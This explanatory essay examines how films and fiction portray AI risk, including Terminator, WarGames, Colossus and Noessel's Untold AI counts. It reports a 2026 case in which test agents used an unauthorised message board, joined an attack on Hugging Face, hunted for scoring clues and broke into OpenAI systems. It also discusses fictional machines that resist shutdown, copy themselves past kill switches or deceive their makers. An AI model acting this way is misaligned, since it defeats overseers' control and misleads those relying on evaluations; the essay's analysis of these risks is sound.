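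In 2022 skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied by going back to the dialogue of the first two *Terminator* films. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat or because they try to switch it off, and no character in either film says that it hates them. Critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives a speech calling humanity a plague. In skluug's view, the case for worrying about AI needs only two claims, that we may build something more powerful than ourselves and that it may not share our goals, and the *Terminator* films contain both. Skluug argues that speakers who say the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describe machines killing everyone, will leave listeners confused or suspicious.

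The forum writer concedes that the time travel is silly and that the two sides are too evenly matched. Skynet's machines never invent anything that people can't fight, presumably because the plot needs a contest. A real superintelligence might therefore be "worse than Terminator". The films also show only one kind of disaster, in which a single system quickly becomes powerful enough to attack.

A Vox article said that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*. Citing the AI researcher Paul Christiano, it described machines that gain influence by persuading people. Christiano replied that by "influence" he had meant power over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, so his scenario was more like the film than the article suggested.

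Yglesias defends the films mainly for their politics. In the second film, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research that leads to Skynet, but the third reveals that she only delayed it. Yglesias thinks this is realistic, because armed forces that fear their rivals won't abandon a useful weapon after one act of sabotage. He also argues that a ban by one country would just shift the work to another, so somebody has to solve the technical problem of making powerful AI safe. That doesn't follow, since rivals can sometimes agree to limit a weapon together. Still, an audience that knows Skynet already understands why a government might rush to build something it can't control, which the paperclip factory and the basilisk don't explain.

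The defenders are right about the scripts, but the critics are talking about what people remember, and quoting the script doesn't change that. Yglesias, who has seen the first two films dozens of times, admits that most people remember an android in fights. The best choice may also depend on the audience, since the general public may welcome a familiar film, while engineers and officials, whose jobs reward sober talk, may stop listening.

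### Obedience or rebellion

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) contrasts two machines from film. Skynet protects itself against people, while HAL follows "its mission logic to the point of killing the crew". The essay argues that the obedient machine is the more useful warning for policymakers. An AI may do what we ask in a way we would never accept, whether or not it is conscious. The essay's real cases include a sudden market crash that trading algorithms set off and a YouTube recommender that promoted controversial videos because they kept people watching. Similarly, rewarding a chatbot for human approval during training can teach it to win approval instead of being truthful or helpful.

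The essay therefore advises officials to introduce pre-deployment testing, incident reporting, liability rules and licences for high-risk models without waiting for a machine to become self-aware. A viewer of *The Terminator* would be less likely to think of these measures, because the trouble in the film starts when the machine becomes self-aware.

HAL is an awkward example of obedience, though. The essay begins and ends with his most famous line, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", in which he refuses an order. In the novel he breaks down because he can't obey all his orders, and once he expects to be disconnected, he defends himself much as Skynet does. The essayist partly concedes this, writing that the distinction is becoming irrelevant and that both machines show misaligned optimization. HAL is still the better warning, mainly because the disaster begins with instructions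 that somebody could have checked before the ship left.

Another of the essay's examples shows how easily a story gets treated as evidence. According to the essay, military simulations suggest that drones may disable communication links that interfere with a mission. This closely resembles a story that a US Air Force colonel told at a conference in 2023. He later said that it was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

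### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky called this habit "generalization from fictional evidence", a term he first used in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people's first response was to mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He argued that although people didn't believe the films, they treated the plot as a precedent, as though the nuclear war in *The Terminator* had really happened on another planet and might happen here.

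Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. During a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer, somebody mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has such a connection but isn't especially powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was making excuses for a fictional character. Vinge had written Blumenthal that way, possibly for reasons unrelated to his forecast of the technology.

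Yudkowsky objects partly to how much a film specifies. He describes the question of whether AIs will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit proposition. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so a 100-bit proposition picks out one possibility from 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits, only 2¹⁰⁰ ÷ 2⁹⁸ = 4 are left, and two more bits would settle the matter. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering that particular future, and somebody who starts from the film has skipped that step. The film also leads people to ask who will win the war, and they forget to ask what other kinds of mind somebody might build or how the outcome depends on how the first one is made.

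Yudkowsky also thought that a two-hour film could badly distort people's judgment of probabilities, since laboratory studies had found that glimpsing a single word could shift it. Psychologists have since failed to replicate some well-known results of this kind, so that part of the 2007 essay is now weaker, but the objection to using films as evidence doesn't depend on it.

Both sides of the *Terminator* quarrel treat fiction as evidence about the real danger. skluug argues that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might. This inference is weak, because writers would want such a good plot even if the danger were imaginary. Sceptics make the same mistake when they dismiss the danger because the films are silly. The paperclip maximizer is also an invention. It can show what follows if a powerful machine has a worthless goal, but estimating the chance that someone will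 build such a machine requires other evidence.

A forecaster can divide her belief among several futures, but an author has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which a hero carries a titanium sword into an alien spacecraft with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent. Authors choose what suits the story, so the number of films with AI villains reflects what writers and audiences like and isn't evidence of how likely such AIs are. In a 2002 paper that Yudkowsky quotes, Bostrom asked when anybody had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nobody to take its place. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes beating robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". If the Entity, the AI villain in the Mission: Impossible films, killed everybody in an afternoon, the hero Ethan Hunt would have nothing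 to do.

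## How the stories end: switches, viruses and changes of heart

A film needs a contest and a winner, and the win usually comes in the last few minutes through an act the audience can see. This often leads to a magic-fix ending, which removes the danger without solving its cause.

We can check these endings against instrumental convergence. A machine that has reason to protect itself and its goal also has reason to copy itself, spread the copies out and hide its intentions. Most films avoid this difficulty by giving the machine a convenient weakness. For example, it may exist as a single copy, stay in one place, fail to see the hero coming, wait too long, or drop its goal when somebody finds the right argument.

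### Teaching the machine

*WarGames* (1983) begins with a drill in which many American missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys. Military engineers decide to take people out of the silos and put a computer called WOPR in charge. David Lightman, a teenage hacker looking for a games company, dials into WOPR by accident and picks a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR can't tell simulation from reality. It keeps playing after David disconnects, sends the generals false reports of a Soviet attack and starts working out the launch codes.

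Nobody dares unplug WOPR, because the missiles will launch if it goes down. David and Stephen Falken, the AI researcher whose work WOPR is based on, tell it to play tic-tac-toe against itself. Every game is a draw. WOPR then runs through all the nuclear wars it has devised, finds no winner in any of them and gives up control of the missiles, concluding that "the only winning move is not to play".

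WOPR wants the same thing at the end as at the beginning, though this looks like a change of heart. It wanted to win, learned that nobody could win this game, and offered Falken a game of chess instead. A machine that protects its goal has no reason to resist learning a fact. The apology in the Misalignment Museum is harder to explain, because that AI seems to have acquired new values.

The lesson works only because WOPR counts mutual destruction as a draw. Somebody evidently wrote survival into its definition of victory, as Wiener had thought necessary. If it had counted enemy cities destroyed minus American cities lost, some of its wars would probably have had a winner, and WOPR would have had a reason to fight one of them. It stops without needing to understand that the missiles are real or that people would die. Falken is lucky that the true answer to WOPR's question also saves everybody.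 The truth wouldn't help him against a paperclip maximizer, because the earth really does contain a great deal of iron that could be made into paperclips.

### Infecting it

In *Transcendence* (2014), Evelyn Caster uploads the mind of her dying husband Will, an AI researcher, into a quantum computer. Once online, the uploaded Will builds a research centre in a desert town, where it heals the sick with nanoparticles that also let it control them. The government and an anti-technology group plan to destroy the machine with a virus. Evelyn infects herself so that the machine will take in the virus when it uploads her mind.

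The machine recognises the trap immediately but spreads the virus anyway, because a militant is threatening to kill Will's best friend, Max, and Evelyn asks the machine to save him. Artillery fire has left it with only enough power to heal the wounded Evelyn or to spread the virus.

The virus therefore needs the machine's consent. It would fail against a machine that cared only about its own projects, which would have let Max die and is probably the kind that people most need to destroy. The last scenes suggest that the machine really was Will and that he had been repairing the damage to nature for Evelyn's sake. Jack Paglen's script does at least account for copies. Will has spread through the world's networked computers, so the virus brings down modern technology along with him. Even then, a few nanoparticles survive in the couple's garden, behind a cage that blocks radio signals.

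The Entity in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) has also spread everywhere, so the writers had to bring it to one place. They have it plan to wait out its nuclear war in a bunker. Luther, the team's hacker, writes a program called the Poison Pill. Ethan Hunt connects it to a module, recovered from a sunken submarine, that holds the Entity's source code. This fools the Entity into entering a small drive instead of the bunker's computers, and Hunt's colleague Grace traps it there just before the missiles launch.

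For this plan to work, the Entity has to move into the bunker without leaving a copy of itself elsewhere, although software is easy to copy. It also has to predict Luther's death, which it announces to Hunt, yet miss the trap Luther has built. And the code from the wreck still has to describe the Entity well, even though the Entity has since taken over much of the world's information.

Copies are the hardest of these problems. Suppose a virus has a 99 per cent chance of destroying any one copy, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of destroying all *n* copies is then

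0.99ⁿ

which is about 37 per cent for 100 copies and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. Luther's chances could be better than this, because identical copies share the same flaws and a virus that kills one may well kill them all. They could also be worse, because the surviving copies would know that somebody was attacking them.

Grace gives Hunt the drive, so the film ends with a boxed AI in the care of one man. The director of the CIA, who had wanted to control the Entity, leaves with a burnt-out module. Nothing in the film stops his government, or any other, from building another AI like the Entity.

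### A better machine and a glass of water

Stark and Banner try to defeat Ultron with a second AI, loading JARVIS, Stark's old assistant, into a synthetic body that Ultron had ordered for himself. The other Avengers try to stop them, which is reasonable because the two men secretly made Ultron. The new being, Vision, wins the team's trust by lifting Thor's hammer, which only the worthy can do, and later destroys Ultron's last drone.

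The hammer is a test AI engineers would like to have, because it responds to a mind's actual values and nobody can fool it. In *Person of Interest*, Finch could judge the Machine only by its behaviour. Without the hammer, the Avengers would have had to choose between two powerful AIs they barely knew, both built by the same people.

Using a good AI against a bad one is still a serious idea. Bostrom recommended building a friendly superintelligence partly because it could protect us from other dangers. But the friendly one has to come first, or at least be strong enough to catch up. Anyone who knew how to make Vision on purpose could have made him instead of Ultron.

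In *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), an animated comedy, a family on a road trip has to stop the machines. PAL, a phone assistant whose inventor has replaced her with robots, takes revenge by ordering the robots to capture everyone and launch them into space. The robots break down when they see the family's pug, because they can't classify him as a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread. The joke is fair, since image-recognition software can fail badly on pictures unlike those it was trained on.

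PAL lets the Mitchells' daughter, Katie, explain why people are worth saving. She makes a heartfelt speech about families who stay close in spite of their differences, but PAL rejects it and drops her from a great height. The rejection is a good writing choice, because a machine with other goals could understand such a speech perfectly and not care. Katie survives and knocks PAL's phone into a glass of water. Every robot stops, because PAL kept no backup despite having captured most of humanity.

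### Endings without a cure

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the heroes try several of the usual fixes and fail. The United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear weapons and seals it inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor, so that no enemy can interfere. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The governments quickly restore the link, but too late to save a Soviet town.

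Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, then pretends to have a love affair with a colleague so that Colossus will stop watching them in bed, and they use the privacy to plan. His programmers feed Colossus a test program meant to overload it, and it has them executed. The governments begin secretly replacing the detonators in their missiles with fakes. Colossus has been watching this too, and it explodes two missiles as a warning not to interfere, killing thousands of people. It promises the world peace and plenty under its rule and tells Forbin that people will come to love it, but he answers that this will never happen.

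This is close to the paperclip argument. The makers asked for an end to war and got it in a form that none of them would have accepted. The reactor and the mountain, which were meant to keep out the Soviets, also keep out the makers. As in *Universal Paperclips*, the machine makes the last decisions. But Colossus also has a voice and a taste for grand speeches, which make it more of a tyrant than its orders require.

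D. F. Jones, who wrote the original novel, continued the story in sequels. By the third book, *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), Martians have disabled Colossus so that they can take half of the earth's oxygen, which will kill nearly a quarter of humanity.

The finale of *Silicon Valley* (2019) is set earlier in a disaster, while the makers can still act. The start-up Pied Piper has just made a $100 million deal to run its new internet on AT&T's network. Its founder, Richard, notices that the punctuation in one of his encrypted text messages has been corrected. The AI that compresses the company's data has become so good that it can get through encryption, which could end privacy. Nobody asked for this dangerous ability, which came out of an effort to do something useful, and the AI has no grudge or plan.

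The Ankler's *‘Silicon Valley’ Creators* (2026) describes the show's finale as a race to stop an AI from causing global destruction, in which the team gives up its wealth. Gilfoyle proposes sabotaging the launch because a competitor could pick up the idea if they quietly cancelled it, while a humiliating failure might put everyone off. The plan nearly fails when a conscientious employee finds the faulty code and restores the good version, so Dinesh has to run up a skyscraper and load the faulty code by hand. Thousands of rats pour into the streets of American cities, and the company closes in disgrace.

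The sabotage solves only the immediate problem. Fortune notes that Alec Berg, who wrote and directed the episode, also plays a documentary maker filming the team ten years later. Richard tells him that he has the last copy of the company's algorithm on a thumb drive, then can't find it. Another member of the team now works for the National Security Agency, which would have obvious uses for the algorithm. The world is safe for now because a few people gave up great wealth, and most viewers will see that the next founders may not do the same.

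| Story | What ends the danger | What has to be true for this to work | What a machine protecting its goal could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | WOPR learns that nobody wins | It scores mutual destruction as a draw, and checks before it launches | Keep searching for a war that counts as a win |
| *Transcendence* | A virus | The machine values a friend's life above its own | Refuse to upload Evelyn |
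| *The Final Reckoning* | A trap | The Entity is in one place and doesn't foresee the trap | Copy itself to the bunker and stay elsewhere too |
| *Age of Ultron* | A good AI | Stark can make one in time, and the team can tell that it is good | Hide a copy and avoid the battle |
| *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* | A glass of water | The whole system depends on one phone | Keep a backup |
| *Colossus* | Nothing | No fix works | It already watches its makers and punishes them |
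| *Silicon Valley* | Sabotage by the makers | They notice in time and will give up the money | Hide its new ability until after the launch |

### Nothing to unplug

Nearly all these fixes need one machine that somebody can find. A real case from July 2026 had no such machine. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents ran on several models and were meant to be isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

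Switching off any one agent, as the hero of a story might, would probably have slowed the others down without stopping them. One agent started the main message board, and a later arrival organised much of the work. It gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but its share fell as other coordinators became busier. When an agent's run ended, its messages stayed on the board for the others to read. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something.

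The attack ended undramatically when a large share of the agents' runs stopped together early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't explain, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' remaining access the next day. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after that. But these agents were far from superintelligent, and people could still end their runs and close their accounts. The case is good evidence against assuming that the danger will be in one place, but it doesn't show that people can't regain control.

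### Do tidy endings do harm?

The writers had good reasons for these endings that have little to do with AI. *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* is about a father who doesn't understand his daughter's home videos, so one of those videos, starring the pug, helps defeat the robots. Tic-tac-toe suits *WarGames* because the film is about the futility of nuclear war. According to TV Insider's *‘Silicon Valley’ Series Finale*, Berg and Mike Judge, one of the show's creators, had a similar ending in mind for years. Studios also have money at stake. *WarGames* earned about $125 million, while *Colossus* took barely $300,000 in the cinemas that the trade paper Variety tracked. Universal first released *Colossus* with no publicity, though, so the bleak ending may not explain the low takings.

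Some fixes also represent things that institutions can do. In *WarGames*, before the tic-tac-toe game, Falken and the teenagers persuade the general to hold his fire until somebody confirms that Soviet missiles have hit their targets. Three bases report that they are unharmed. Checking a computer's warning against another source is an ordinary procedure, and here it prevents a war that people were about to start themselves. The opening drill suggests another remedy, keeping officers in the silos who can refuse an order. After seeing the film, President Reagan asked a practical question about military computers. In *The Final Reckoning*, the American president refuses to order a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and viewers can admire her restraint without believing in the Poison Pill.

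Critics worry that a tidy ending leaves people thinking somebody will always find the off switch. Defenders of such endings reply that people stop listening when they have no hope. Climate campaigners have had the same argument for years. Reynolds (2020), in *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they’re pessimistic*, describes the fears that too much pessimism paralyses people and that too much optimism makes them complacent. The article reports on research by Brandi Morris and colleagues, who tested the question by changing only how a climate appeal ended.

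Their first experiment gave 200 Americans the same text with a hopeful or a gloomy ending and asked them to rate the risk from global warming from 0 to 7. The average rating was 5.66 after the gloomy ending and 5.20 after the hopeful one, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). The second experiment showed 449 people a video in two versions that differed only in the last six seconds, although viewers then read a matching closing text. Ratings were again higher after the gloomy version, at 5.56 against 5.17 (*p* = 0.032). Both differences are small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

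The third experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,115 people, added a fatalistic ending in which it was already too late. The ending made no significant difference to whether people believed that their own actions influence climate change. The gloomy and fatalistic versions did arouse stronger feelings, and people with stronger feelings were more likely to think their actions mattered. The researchers concluded that pessimism helps by arousing emotion. The first two experiments modestly support that conclusion for concern about the risk, but the third gives little reason to expect that a bleak ending will make people feel more able to act.

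Other studies found mixed effects from unhappy endings. In one set of experiments, stories about climate change encouraged environmentally friendly behaviour more than informational texts did, particularly when the stories ended badly. But Kloor's *Climate of Fear* describes an experiment in which students read the same climate facts followed by either warnings of disaster or possible solutions. The warnings made some students more sceptical about global warming, mainly those who believed most firmly that the world is fair.

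A story's effect may also depend on when people learn the ending. *The Effect of Ending Disclosure on the Persuasiveness of Narrative PSAs* reports four experiments on public service announcements that tell a story about someone who behaves badly and suffers for it. People found the stories more persuasive when the announcement gave away the bad ending, because they thought more about what the characters could have done to prevent it. That is the fourth of the four questions, and a magic fix discourages people from asking it because the hero has already supplied an answer. But the experiments compared revealing a bad ending with withholding it, so they don't show whether a happy ending would have persuaded people less.

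No published experiment appears to have varied the ending of a story about AI, so the claim that magic-fix endings make audiences complacent is untested. The climate studies are only a rough guide, because an appeal asks its audience to do something and most films don't. Researchers could test the claim fairly easily by showing two groups the same film with different final scenes, then asking both groups how serious the danger is and who should deal with it, and asking again some months later. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in story form with two endings, would be one suitable text.

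## What counts of AI films show

Famous AIs such as HAL, Skynet and Ultron are a poor guide to what most AI films are like. To find out, several researchers and writers have counted features of the films, mostly ones that are easy to see on screen or in a plot summary, such as whether the machine is friend or foe, what kind of body it has and who built it. The machine's reason for harming people is harder to classify, and there is less evidence about it.

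### Friend or foe

*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a Stat Significant newsletter article prompted by *The Final Reckoning*, is by far the largest count. Its author trained a model to find films with an AI character among more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and label that character as humanity's friend or foe. By this count, AI appears in nearly 15 per cent of this decade's mainstream films, after one rise in the 1980s and another that began in the 2010s. The AI is a villain about half the time, and that share has hardly changed in seventy years. If it holds for this decade too, 7 or 8 per cent of the decade's mainstream films have an AI villain.

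The author doesn't report how often the model was right, which matters a good deal when the answer is a steady half. Suppose that the model gives the wrong label to a fraction *e* of the characters, and mistakes friends for foes as often as foes for friends. If the true share of villains is *v*, the model will report

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*v*

If a model mislabelled three AIs in ten, it would count 42 per cent as villains in a decade when the true share was 30 per cent, and 58 per cent in a decade when it was 70. Such mistakes push every decade's figure towards half and hide real changes, and a model that guessed at random would give about half every time. The true share may still be near half, and checking a few hundred of the labels by hand could show whether it is.

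Giving each film one label also fits some stories badly. In *Terminator 2*, as the author points out, a heroic AI fights an evil one. More importantly, a foe need not be a villain in the sense of villain framing. A faithful film of the paperclip maximizer would get the same label as *Age of Ultron*, because both machines threaten humanity. The figure of one half therefore measures how often screen AIs are dangerous, not how often they are spiteful. The author goes further and turns it into "roughly a 50% chance that AI will seek our annihilation", although plenty of dangerous machines want much less than that, such as HAL, who only wanted to finish his mission.

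### Bodies and loyalties

Film robots look much friendlier when researchers include servant robots in their counts. In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) tagged 108 robots from 134 films and series. They describe these titles as some of the best in science fiction, but a title needed only a score above 5 out of 10 on the film database IMDb. Of the robots, 74 had a human shape, and 68 of those could interact with people at an almost human level.

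The definition of a robot is loose. The list includes Skynet, Samantha (the bodiless voice in *Her*) and Iron Man, a human in a powered suit.

Among 59 robots in the role of servant or assistant, 49 were loyal to their owners. This count covers different machines from the one that found villains in half of all AI films, since it excludes soldiers such as the T-1000 in *Terminator 2*. Saffari and colleagues also put robots that abandon their duties during the story, like Sonny in *I, Robot*, in a separate category, the "freedmen", who make up about 15 per cent of the total. If the 59 exclude the freedmen as well, the loyalty figure is partly true by definition.

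### Who builds the machines

The University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI* (2023) describes a count of the characters who make AI in films, rather than the AI characters themselves. Kanta Dihal, Stephen Cave and colleagues selected the 142 most influential films featuring AI, made between 1920 and 2020, from a list of more than 1,400. Of the 116 characters who worked on AI professionally, 92 per cent were men, compared with 78 per cent of the real AI workforce. The nine women include an alien from a *Transformers* film and a female emoji.

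The films present 37 of the 116 AI scientists and engineers as geniuses, and only one of the 37 is a woman. About 22 per cent of the male scientists and engineers build a human-like AI to satisfy a private desire, such as replacing a dead relative or making an ideal lover. These men have little in common with the well-meaning programmers in Bostrom's paper.

The researchers argue that films like *Iron Man* and *Ex Machina* lead people to see AI as the product of lone male geniuses. The university's published figures support "male" much better than "lone". Two thirds of the characters are not geniuses, and the team also observed that AI on screen often comes from male-dominated corporations or the military, which employ many people. A film can combine a lone genius with a large organization, as in *Ex Machina*, where Nathan owns a huge company but works by himself in the mountains. Counting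 geniuses doesn't show how often films turn a technical mistake into one man's arrogance, because that requires recording whose mistake it was in each film.

### What a viewer might conclude

In 2018, Chris Noessel, a designer who writes about the interfaces in science fiction, published a series of blog posts called *Untold AI*. He asked what viewers would learn about real AI from these stories, and how that compares with what experts urge.

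Noessel began with a list of titles. The people at the workshop wrote down every screen AI they could think of, and he added more from Wikipedia and IMDb. The list came to about 120 films and series, starting with *Metropolis* (1927).

For each title, Noessel then asked what it implies we should do about AI right now, regardless of what its makers had intended. He reasoned that if nothing in a story marks its AI as unusual, viewers may fairly take it as typical, so *Demon Seed*, whose AI is simply evil, teaches that AI will be evil. A story could teach several lessons at once. He found 35 lessons in all, and in *Untold AI* he ranked them by the number of titles with each one. He called the tagging "much more of a craft than a science".

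Next he collected manifestos from groups that think about the future of AI. As he explains in *Untold AI*, he condensed them into a single list of imperatives. One is that people must be able to correct or unplug an AI without retaliation. Finally he matched the lessons to the imperatives. The lesson that AI will seek to subjugate us matched two imperatives: that an AI must not do things we don't want, and that its goals must agree with ours.

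The most common lesson in AI films is that AI will be a useful servant, and the second is that evil people will use AI for evil. Several other lessons match ideas from the thought experiments, or the ways popular media usually change them.

| Lesson on screen | Rank out of 35 | Closest idea |
|---|---|---|
| AI will seek to subjugate us | 3 | Villain framing |
| AI will deceive us | 4 | The boxed AI's persuasion |
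| AI will seek liberation | 6 | The boxed AI's escape |
| AI will be evil | 7 | Villain framing |
| Humans will be immaterial to AI | 15 | The paperclip maximizer's indifference |
| AI will learn to value life | 18 | The change of heart, a magic-fix ending |
| AI will be an unreasonable optimizer | 23 | The paperclip maximizer's single goal |
| AI will resist changes to its goal | 25 | Instrumental convergence |
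| AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways | 26 | Outer misalignment |

The boxed AI has done well on screen, and the paperclip maximizer has done badly. No lesson on the list corresponds to inner misalignment.

The ranks depend on how finely Noessel divided the lessons. The bottom three would rank higher if they were combined into one lesson, but so would evil and subjugation. A machine may also subjugate people for the kind of reasons Bostrom describes, as Colossus does when it imposes peace. The table is still decent evidence that films have shown wicked machines more often than literal-minded ones.

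Noessel thought that by 2018 films had mostly stopped showing inherently evil AI, apart from the *Terminator* series, because newer films give the machine some reason for what it does. The share of AI villains could still have stayed level, since a machine with a reason can be a villain. He dates the heyday of the evil AI inconsistently, from 1965 to 1985 in one post and from the 1980s to 2005 in another. His list has at most one title a year until 1977, so the early part of any trend is based on very few stories.

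### What films leave out, and what they make up

Noessel reports in *Untold AI video* that 22 of the experts' imperatives had a match on screen and 27 had none. He later added Google's AI principles and a manifesto he had helped write, which raised the number without a match to 29.

Most of what is missing from the films is the ordinary work of institutions. The manifestos call for anybody affected by an AI's decision to be able to object and have a human review it, and for AI systems to explain their reasoning and state how confident they are. They also call for ways to measure when a system is becoming dangerous, liability law, help for people whose jobs disappear, and legislators who know more about AI and work with researchers. Some of this is close to what the Brookings essay on HAL recommended to officials. According to Noessel, films leave these subjects out because building things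 is slow and repetitive to watch, and because a story about monitoring an AI has to explain both the AI and the monitor before anything can happen.

Some of the 27 missing imperatives are open to dispute. Noessel counts the manifestos' call for reliable AI as missing because, in his view, every AI on screen is reliable, but HAL's false fault report in *2001* is a clear counterexample. He also lists the call for superintelligences that balance each other as missing, even though "multiple AIs balance" is one of his own 35 lessons. A second person doing the same matching would probably get a different total, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact number.

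Noessel also found 12 lessons on screen that no manifesto shared. The most common are that AIs will be a special class of citizen, that AI will be evil, and that a machine will suddenly acquire feelings by accident. He dismissed questions about citizenship because experts then thought general AI was a long way off, a reason that is less convincing now. The lesson he disliked most is that a machine will learn to value life because people are so lovable, as in *Chappie* and the Misalignment Museum's story. He objected that people would have to put such values in from the start.

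That objection is reasonable, but it assumes that AI will mostly be what we program it to be, which leaves out inner misalignment. A spilled drink won't make a computer fall in love, which is Noessel's example of the silliest version of the plot, but by classing unplanned feelings as pure fiction he comes close to dismissing the serious idea too.

He finished with a ranking of the titles that stick closest to the experts' concerns. A title's score was

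(matched lessons − 5 × myths) × review rating

so one myth wiped out five good lessons. *Person of Interest* won easily, and *Colossus* came third. *The Terminator* came eighth, partly because it shows why people need an off switch that works, a result its defenders might like to quote. The review rating makes this a measure of quality as well as accuracy. On average, reviewers rated titles with an unreasonable optimizer at 60 per cent and titles with an inherently evil AI at 64, so they don't seem to have much preference between the two.

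### Counting motives

None of these counts separates malice from a misaligned goal. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to improve the behaviour of robots, comes closer by sorting the reasons fictional AIs make problematic decisions. "Utilitarian calculation" accounts for 14.6 per cent. One example is a shopping agent in a well-known AI textbook that recommends whatever brings in the most profit instead of what would satisfy the customer, a small-scale case of outer misalignment without malice.

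The category doesn't settle the question, however, because a machine that hates people can also calculate, and Roko's AI would torture donors on utilitarian grounds without any ill will. The 14.6 per cent figure is not a share of films alone, since the sample also includes television, novels and textbooks. Some of the explanations are guesses, such as the suggestion that the machine in one case of civilian deaths "may have misinterpreted its mission directive".

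A proper count of motives would need at least two people to watch each film separately and report how often they agreed. They would record what the machine wanted, where that goal came from, and whether it harmed people out of hostility or because they were in its way. HAL would be a good test, because someone who had read Clarke's novel would probably code him differently from someone who had only seen the film.

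### Missing stories

Academic researchers have complained about gaps like those Noessel found. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of English-language research, describes a study in which Jennifer Chubb and colleagues asked experts about the stories people tell about AI. The experts thought that two kinds crowd out the rest: AI as a threat, and AI as a quick fix for problems that need more thought. Some said duller stories were missing, such as ones about AI in factories and postal sorting. The experts gave impressions rather than counts, and were considering news coverage and technology companies as well as fiction.

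Pintér contrasts this with *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), in which Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues worked with critics and writers to analyse 115 fictional AI systems. They sorted the systems into human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. Pintér takes this variety as a sign that complaints about stereotyped AI are too simple, and suggests that experts may overlook the variety or that the media keep repeating a few typical examples.

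Another possible explanation is that Osawa and colleagues chose their 115 systems partly for their diversity. Their list therefore shows that unusual AIs exist, but it can't show that they are common. The experts could be right about what most people see, even if a determined reader can find the variety that Osawa and colleagues describe.

Pintér also observes that media scholars who study AI mostly analyse news rather than science fiction. That may help explain why so much of the counting comes from a newsletter and a designer's hobby blog.

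### Whose films, and who saw them

The counts mostly describe Hollywood. Saffari and colleagues admit that nearly all their films were in English and regret largely missing Japanese animation. Of Noessel's 120 titles, 103 came at least partly from American companies, although India makes nearly three times as many films as the United States. These figures, including the steady half, therefore don't show what the world watches.

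None of the counts measures how many people saw each film, either. Suppose ten AI films come out in a year, five with AI villains and five with friendly machines. If one of the villain films sells 100 million tickets and the other nine films sell a million each, villain films make up half the releases but 95 per cent of ticket sales (104 million of 109 million). If the hit were about a friendly machine instead, the friendly films would have 95 per cent of sales.

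Time on screen matters too. Noessel counted *Age of Ultron* and *Star Trek: The Next Generation* equally, though he remarked that audiences have probably spent far longer with Data, the android who wants to be human, than with Ultron.

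## Fiction written to keep the argument intact

Films rarely show a machine that misreads an instruction or protects its goal, so several people who worry about AI have written such stories themselves. They have added research links, forecasts or a speech to camera to keep the plot from replacing the reasoning. This mostly works, but people can easily mistake a story that looks like research for a prediction.

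### From fan fiction to a bestseller

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) is a fan novel about the cartoon *My Little Pony* by the pseudonymous author Iceman. A studio builds an AI to run an online game set in the cartoon's world, and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI's designer has thought about safety and forbids it to alter anyone's mind without consent. The AI obeys, but it offers to scan people's brains and give them happy lives as ponies, and it is so persuasive that almost everyone agrees. It then takes the earth apart to build computers, moves on to other stars and destroys any alien life that doesn't fit its definition of human.

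Iceman kept Bostrom's false utopia, which most retellings of the paperclip maximizer dropped. The AI's goal is nearly right, so readers can't object that nobody would build it. The ponies really are happy. Readers still disagree about whether the book has a happy ending.

*Slaughterbots* (2017) is a short film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. They showed it at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. In the film, a chief executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive into the skull. News reports then describe swarms killing politicians and students, and Russell tells viewers that the film only combines existing technologies. The drones have no goals of their own and people choose the targets, so the remedy is a treaty. Paul Scharre, a former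 US soldier who writes about military technology, objected that the film assumed governments would mass-produce such drones and no defence would work. Russell and his colleagues published a reply, so the film at least led both sides to argue about its assumptions.

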